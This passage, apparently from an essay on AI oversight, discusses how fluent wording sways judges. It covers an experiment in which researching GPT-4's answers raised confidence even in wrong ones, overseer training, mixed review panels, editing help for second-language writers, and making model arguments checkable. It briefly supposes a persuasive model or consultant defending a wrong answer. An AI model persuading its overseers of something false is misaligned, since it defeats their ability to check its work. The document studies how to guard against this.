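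More time might help if judges used it to look for mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 people judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the answers were usually right. They read each answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 that were supposed to help them check the answer.

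The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though it raised their confidence more when the answers were right. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. People with the checking questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Simply trusting GPT-4 would have given 75%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the checking questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. The experiment did not vary the wording or include a group with less time, but it does show that extra time and a list of questions are not enough if the questions are poor and the judge is looking for confirmation.

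Training overseers to separate wording from substance is still mostly a proposal. Wistrich and Rachlinski recommend training and feedback for judges, partly because judges seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Overseers could practise on arguments with known answers and learn immediately when good wording had misled them. The practice would need to include awkward but sound arguments as well as polished but flawed ones, or overseers might learn only to distrust polish.

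The experiments on reviewing also have not tested whether recruiting judges with varied language backgrounds helps. A mixed panel would dilute a bias that only some members had, but not one they all shared. For example, if half of the panel lowered awkward papers' chance of acceptance by 12 percentage points and the other half didn't, the average penalty would be 6 points. Non-native speakers are not necessarily more lenient, as Lepp's interview with a researcher from China showed.

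### Helping writers to be clearer

Having an editor work with the author avoids some of these problems. The editor can ask what an unclear sentence means, and the author can reject a change that removes a qualification. The judge then reads text the author has approved. For researchers writing in a second language, this is the best-supported remedy. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing made economists' verdicts more favorable, though it may not have made them more accurate.

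AI editing is much cheaper, but it has the risks of automatic rewriting. Writers may accept a change to their meaning without noticing it, particularly in a language they know less well. The edited text may also sound like AI, which some reviewers distrust.

Better writing does not make judges harder to mislead, because a consultant defending a wrong answer can use an editor as well as an honest consultant can. Editing is therefore better suited to peer review, where the concern is that judges overlook sound work, than to oversight of a persuasive model that may be wrong.

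AI models already write fluently, so developers have more to gain from making the models' arguments easy to check. They could ask models to put each qualification next to the claim it limits and to cite evidence that the judge can look up. But even simple instructions about style can have side effects. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that asking a model to be concise makes it seem less expert. Training models to give checkable answers has helped people assess school math, where the right answers were known. For other arguments, developers would need to test whether clearer versions helped judges tell sound arguments from flawed ones.
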